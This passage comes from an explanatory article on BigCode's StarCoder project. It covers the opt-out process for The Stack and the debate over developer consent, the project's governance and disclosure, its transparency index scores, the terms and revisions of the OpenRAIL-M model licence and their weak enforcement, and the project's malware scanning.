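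Anyone who downloads an old version still gets the code that its owner withdrew, and the only safeguard is the terms of use, which is a serious weakness in the process. The developer also argued that BigCode had broken its own rule on updating by training StarCoder2 on v2.0.1. But v2.1 was a later version, and the rule applies to copies of the dataset, not to models already trained on it. The only reply came from another user, who was training models on the dataset and promised to leave the repository out.

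arborelia posted almost the same complaint on the page for the first StarCoder, with the claim that BigCode had trained that model on The Stack v2.0. This is a mistake. StarCoder's training data came from v1.2, which had no unlicensed code in it by design, so the complaint about v2 applies to StarCoder2 only.

### What developers said about the opt-out

BigCode studied developers' opinions between January and March 2023. Project members interviewed people at the Alan Turing Institute and The Turing Way, a community that writes a guide to open and reproducible research. They also held two open workshops, one for Open Data Day and one at the Mozilla Festival. In all, 50 people took part, mainly from North America and Europe. They included research scientists, software engineers, community managers and leaders of research projects.

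Most participants were neutral or positive about their permissively licensed work being used for training. All participants liked the lookup tool, and nobody interviewed wanted to opt out. Hughes and colleagues concluded that people valued knowing about the use of their code and having a choice.

These participants are a poor guide to what programmers in general think. Many came from organisations and events concerned with open research, and the Alan Turing Institute employed one of the nine people who wrote the Governance Card. They were also responding to a dataset meant to contain only permissively licensed code, so their answers are weak evidence of opinion on the unlicensed code in v2 and v3.

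On the original form, BigCode asked people who opted out for their reasons. Some wanted an opt-in system, under which BigCode would use code only with prior permission. Others thought it unfair to use their work without payment, or said that their code contained personal information. Some considered their code too poor to train on. Some also feared legal liability if someone traced a model's faulty output back to their work. BigCode (2023) included several of these objections in a talk about StarCoder, beginning with the demand for opt-in.

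For a survey reported in *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) emailed 50 developers who had opted out of The Stack, and six responded. Three brought up opt-in consent when asked what ethical sourcing should mean. One wanted it even for MIT-licensed code, if the author had released the code before language models became widespread.

When asked whether any existing code model met the standard, three of the six said no, two said partly and one said yes. The one who said yes praised OLMo 2, another open model, for not using data without consent, but Xu and colleagues point out that OLMo 2 also relied on The Stack.

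Six volunteers can't represent everyone who opted out, and the first line of the invitation reminded them of their opt-out request, which may have led them to think about consent. But their answers fit the reasons on BigCode's own form. At least some of these developers objected to having to ask, so an easier removal process would not have solved the problem for them.

### Should BigCode have asked first?

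This objection led to an argument in *Opt-out form* between a developer with the username ghisvail and clem of Hugging Face. clem called The Stack a practical middle ground because it was large enough to train good models and more open than the usual practice of copying all of GitHub in secret. ghisvail replied that consent means permission, which nobody had requested, and that secret copying was not the only alternative because Hugging Face could have asked developers.

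clem's comparison is a good reason to prefer BigCode to companies that hide their training data. But it does not answer ghisvail, because doing better than secretive companies is compatible with owing programmers more. clem also said it would be great to have an opt-in dataset and offered to help anyone who would lead the work.

Asking every owner for consent would be difficult because, as Xu and colleagues note, datasets like this draw on millions of repositories, whose owners may not provide contact details. They suggest building a system to record consent, and advise owners who object to adopt licences that forbid AI training. Under the rules for v3, such a licence would keep code out only if the licence detector recognised it, because Hugging Face keeps files with no detected licence.

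The other main defence is that a permissive licence already gives permission. In the NixOS thread, one participant asked why anyone would contribute to a project under the MIT licence, which allows use "without restriction", and then object to a particular use. This participant argued that people with strong views about how others use their work should express them when they choose a licence. The objector answered that someone can want others to benefit from their code without wanting it in a training set, and added that they did not expect AI companies to keep the copyright notice.

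Another contributor to the thread doubted that removal would achieve much, since commercial models had probably already trained on the code. The objector replied that opting out had no downside and might keep the code out of future models. Some contributors wanted AI models to train on their code so that the models would be better at helping people use NixOS. Posts in favour of allowing training received up to 14 likes and the objector's no more than five, although likes on one forum are only a rough measure of opinion.

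For permissively licensed code, the defenders have a strong legal case, provided that users meet the licence conditions. It is less clear that the licences express informed consent. A participant in *Opt-out form* accepted that the Apache 2.0 licence gives consent under copyright, but pointed out that it was some 20 years old. Human research subjects must understand the likely consequences before they agree to take part, and programmers who chose Apache 2.0 in 2010 could not have foreseen code models. The participant suggested that Hugging Face help design new licences that let authors accept or refuse such uses.

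The licence defence does not cover unlicensed code, so defenders have to rely on fair use for that code. One participant in the NixOS thread cited *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a US court called the training of language models on copyrighted works "quintessentially transformative". If that reasoning holds for code, a model developer may not need the author's permission under US copyright law. But the author still has not consented, and BigCode set out to let programmers decide whether their code should be used.

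## Openness, participation and the licence on the models

BigCode promised open governance but limited membership to researchers. BigCode's *Organization* requires members to have a professional research background and time to commit to the project. Members usually belonged to a university or a company's research group. A hobbyist with code in The Stack would not normally have qualified, although BigCode invited outside experts to some discussions.

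### Who took part and who decided

By 4 May 2023, BigCode had 675 participants, including guests, according to Hughes and colleagues. Its members came from 62 countries. The United States had 222, more than the next four countries (India, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany) combined. By early 2024, the project had more than 1,100 members.

Members could join any working group or task force. They could also propose a new group and offer to lead it, but the steering committee had to approve it. If members of a group could not agree, the group's leader led further discussion, and the steering committee decided only as a last resort. Harm de Vries of ServiceNow and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face led the committee, with a core team that began with three people from each company. Hughes and colleagues don't mention elections or any seats reserved for volunteers.

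The two companies contributed the work of an estimated six full-time employees for the length of the project, and volunteers gave at least as much time by the same estimate. Volunteers therefore did about half the work or more, but the companies kept the final say. Before anyone else could join, ServiceNow had collected the first data and the founders had set the first technical goal.

Outsiders influenced later decisions. For example, people from the legal technology community helped identify the licences accepted for The Stack v1.1, and a working group on law, ethics and governance helped plan how BigCode would collect and manage data.

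### What BigCode disclosed

BigCode published its training data, model weights and code, along with technical reports on how it made them. In November 2022, it put the training logs of its first models online so that people could follow the runs. It did not release the original 102-terabyte collection from which it filtered The Stack v1. Only the project's stewards can access it, for research and tasks such as tracing where code came from.

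Hughes and colleagues also give the figures behind their estimates of carbon emissions:

| | SantaCoder | StarCoderBase |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time (GPU hours) | 14,284 | 320,256 |
| Electricity | 4,285 kWh | 89,672 kWh |
| Carbon intensity of the electricity | 0.029 kg per kWh | 0.155 kg per kWh |
| Reported emissions (CO2 equivalent) | 124 kg | 16.68 tonnes |

The method is to multiply the electricity used by its carbon intensity, then by 1.2 for cooling and other data centre overheads. This gives the reported figure for StarCoderBase. For SantaCoder it gives 149 kilograms, more than the reported figure, so BigCode seems to have left out the multiplication by 1.2. The mistake is small, and readers can find it only because BigCode published the inputs.

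Emissions also depended heavily on where BigCode trained each model. It trained SantaCoder in Montreal, where electricity is much cleaner than at the Amazon data centre it used for StarCoderBase. Training StarCoderBase with Montreal's electricity would have caused about 3 tonnes of emissions.

The record of financial costs is less complete. Hughes and colleagues give dollar amounts for annotating personal information and for a community meetup in New Orleans, which cost about $6,000, but not for processor time or salaries.

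### StarCoder's score in the transparency index

In May 2024, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 AI developers on how much they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no questions. BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, which the index treated as one developer, got the highest score, 85 points, for StarCoder. The average was 58 and the lowest score was 33.

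StarCoder earned all 32 points for information about the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power. No developer other than BigCode earned points for describing who created its training data, the data's copyright status, its licences or the personal information in it. On the two questions about giving outsiders access to training data, the 14 developers together earned only two of 28 possible points (7%), both of which went to BigCode.

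Stanford CRFM lists the 15 points that StarCoder missed:

- Five were for safeguards built into the model.
- Two were for tests of the model's trustworthiness.
- Seven were for information about use after release, including how BigCode monitors use, how many people the model affects and how users can seek redress for harm.
- One was for demonstrating the model's limitations.

No developer earned four of the seven points about use after release, so BigCode was not unusually secretive there. It also earned none of the five points for safeguards, which is more revealing. BigCode cited its removal of malicious files from the training data and its tools for finding copied code, but the scorers counted these as measures applied to the data rather than the model. Stating that the model had no safeguards would have earned two of the five points, because the index rewards disclosure, not safety. BigCode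 did earn a point for reporting that it had no way to detect code written by StarCoder.

Bommasani and colleagues also wrongly list BigCode among the developers that used no outside data workers. The StarCoder report describes the workers hired through Toloka. The score applies to the 2023 model, so it does not cover StarCoder2 or the unlicensed code in its training data.

The next edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies and did not include BigCode, Hugging Face or ServiceNow. IBM came first at 95, xAI and Midjourney came last at 14, and the average fell to about 41. IBM's score is not directly comparable with StarCoder's because the 2025 edition used new questions and stricter standards for some of the old ones (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

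Publishing weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. Among the companies with open models in the 2025 edition, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

### What the model licence allows and forbids

Anyone who wants StarCoder's weights must first accept the BigCode OpenRAIL-M v1 licence. RAIL stands for "Responsible AI License", and the M means that it covers a model. AboutCode's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement* reproduces the full text. The main clauses work as follows:

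- **Paragraphs 2 and 3** grant free, worldwide and perpetual copyright and patent licences, including for commercial use.
- **Paragraph 4** makes these rights conditional on avoiding the uses listed in an attachment.
- **Paragraph 5** lets people share the model or a modified version under a licence of their choice, as long as it includes the same restrictions or similar ones with the same purpose. They must also pass on a copy of the BigCode licence, keep the copyright notices and model card, and document their changes to at least the same standard.
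- **Paragraph 6** says that BigCode claims no rights in the model's output, but users must still follow the licence when they use that output.
- **Paragraph 7** reserves the right to restrict use that violates the licence, remotely or otherwise.
- **Paragraphs 10 and 11** exclude warranties and most liability.

These duties apply broadly under the licence's definitions. Offering the model through a website counts as sharing it. A new model trained on StarCoder's output counts as a modified version, so a company can't avoid the restrictions by training another model that way.

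The attachment lists 14 forbidden uses. Several depend on the user's purpose, such as spreading false or personal information to harm someone, impersonating people in order to deceive, and discriminating against people on legally protected grounds. The list also covers breaking the law, exploiting minors, harassing people, making malware and publishing machine-generated material without saying so.

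Some of the restrictions have little to do with writing code. BigCode explains that it included them because anyone can retrain an open model for other tasks. It also accepts that the list cannot cover every harmful use.

### How the licence changed

BigCode based its licence on one by BigScience (2022). It released SantaCoder under an interim version, the *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License* (BigCode, 2022), and then revised the terms for StarCoder.

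| Subject | BigScience, August 2022 | BigCode v0.1, December 2022 | BigCode v1, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Not named | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Using the latest model version | Reasonable efforts required | No duty | No duty |
| Fully automated decisions that harm legal rights or create binding obligations | Forbidden | Forbidden | Some allowed if disclosed |
| Medical advice | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden as a substitute for professional advice |
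| Justice, policing, immigration and asylum | No generating information for these purposes | Same | No fully automated decisions |
| Discrimination | Forbidden if intended or if it is the effect | Same | Forbidden if intended |
| Restrictions on shared versions | At least the same | At least the same | The same or equivalent |

In its questions and answers on v1, BigCode lists banning malware and dropping the duty to update among its changes to the BigScience licence. Both changes were already in BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*. The malware ban was an obvious addition for a code model, though BigScience's ban on illegal uses would already have covered much of it. Dropping the duty to update gave companies more stability, but it also limited the effect of opting out.

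Most of the changes in v1 made the restrictions narrower. For example, a company's hiring tool might reject older applicants more often without anyone intending it to. Under v0.1, that effect alone could breach the ban on discrimination. Under v1, the ban applies only if the company meant to discriminate, so BigCode would have to show that the tool broke the law or another restriction. The narrower wording is easier for honest companies to follow, but intentions are harder to prove than effects.

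The new rule on automated decisions is also unclear. Its exception applies when the user discloses that a machine created or changed an obligation. For example, BigCode says StarCoder may write and activate a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, if the user discloses this. But the exception mentions only obligations, so a decision that harms someone's legal rights without creating or changing an obligation may be forbidden even with disclosure.

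BigCode made v1 stricter by adding a duty to document changes and removing the word "irrevocable" from the copyright and patent grants. Together with paragraph 4, the removal strengthens the argument that people who break the rules lose their right to use the model. SantaCoder's model card later also switched to v1, in a Hugging Face edit titled *Update README.md*.

### Building a coding assistant with StarCoder

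BigCode illustrates the licence with a company that wants to sell a coding assistant:

1. The company accepts the licence and trains StarCoder further for its product. The assistant now counts as a modified version of the model.
2. It offers the assistant online, which counts as sharing, so it must bind its customers to the use restrictions.
3. It can copy BigCode's wording into its terms of service or write equivalent restrictions of its own. In the example, the company writes its own because its other contracts already contain similar clauses.
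4. It gives customers a copy of the BigCode licence and publishes documentation that covers everything in StarCoder's model card, along with its own changes.
5. It tells users that a model generates the code.

Under v0.1, the company would have had to include at least the original restrictions, even if its contracts already contained equivalent ones.

If a customer then uses the assistant to write ransomware, the customer has broken the company's terms. The company runs the service, so it can cut off the account. BigCode would probably not know unless someone reported the violation.

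### Objections to the licence

Because of the restrictions, StarCoder does not meet the Open Source Initiative (OSI) definition of open source, which bars licences from discriminating against fields of use. BigCode concedes this but argues that people who create a model should do as much as they can to prevent harm from it while still releasing it openly.

This is a reasonable position, but it treats the project's users differently from the programmers who supplied the code. A programmer who publishes under the MIT licence lets BigCode use the work for any purpose, and BigCode then attaches conditions to the model it trains on that work. Even so, StarCoder is more open than many models about its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the training-data information that OSI's definition requires.

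The more serious objection is that BigCode can do little to enforce the licence. BigCode acknowledges that the model has no built-in mechanism for restricting use. A company that runs the model as an online service can withdraw a customer's access, but nobody can withdraw access from a person who has downloaded the weights.

BigCode told Stanford CRFM that it would consider "all appropriate enforcement actions" if someone broke the licence, and asked people to report violations by email or on its public forums. Stanford gave BigCode a point for this procedure but none for monitoring. Hugging Face counted 18,712 downloads of StarCoder in the month before 12 February 2024, and 118 applications on its own site that used the model, but these counts don't show what people did with it.

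Some evidence suggests that developers pass the licence on. The Hugging Face page for a later model, *minotaur-15B-GGML*, carries the BigCode licence label and asks users to accept the restrictions before downloading. ServiceNow publishes model cards for the products it built on StarCoder, which fits the duty to document changes, but it co-led the project and so isn't a typical user. Two examples can't establish how common compliance is, and the audit of licence notices across the whole field gives little reason to expect it to be widespread.

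Even without much enforcement, the licence may influence companies with lawyers and reputations to protect. It is unlikely to stop someone who wants to write malware, which is already illegal in many places.

### Malware and insecure code

BigCode's main technical safety measure was to scan its data for malware. It used ClamAV, a free antivirus program, which flagged 142 files in The Stack. BigCode later specified that these were Parquet files, which each pack together many records, so the number of malicious programs could be higher. BigCode marked the files as harmful and warned people about them. It told Stanford CRFM that it had also removed some malicious code from StarCoder's training data.

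Antivirus programs mostly look for known threats. BigCode warned that new threats might be discovered after a release and advised users to scan the data again, perhaps with a second program. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* says The Stack v3 may also contain malicious code.

Scanning for malware does not stop a model from suggesting insecure code. BigCode measured this risk by testing StarCoder on Asleep at the Keyboard, a set of programming tasks used to measure how often a model writes code with security flaws. It also tested for social bias and toxic language, and gave Stanford an example of a sexist answer from the model.

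Stanford accepted the security test as evidence that BigCode had evaluated intentional misuse. But the test covered accidental flaws, so it doesn't show how much the model would help someone write malware, and BigCode cited no other test for intentional misuse.

BigCode left most of the remaining precautions to users. It tells developers to scan generated code for malware, follow secure coding practices and warn their own customers, who should then scan the code again. The StarCoder paper also calls on companies that deploy the model to test it against hostile prompts and add their own safety layer. The licence doesn't require any of these precautions, though they are sensible and a company that runs a product is often better placed to take them than a research project. When Stanford asked how users could seek redress for harm, BigCode pointed to the clause that limits its liability.
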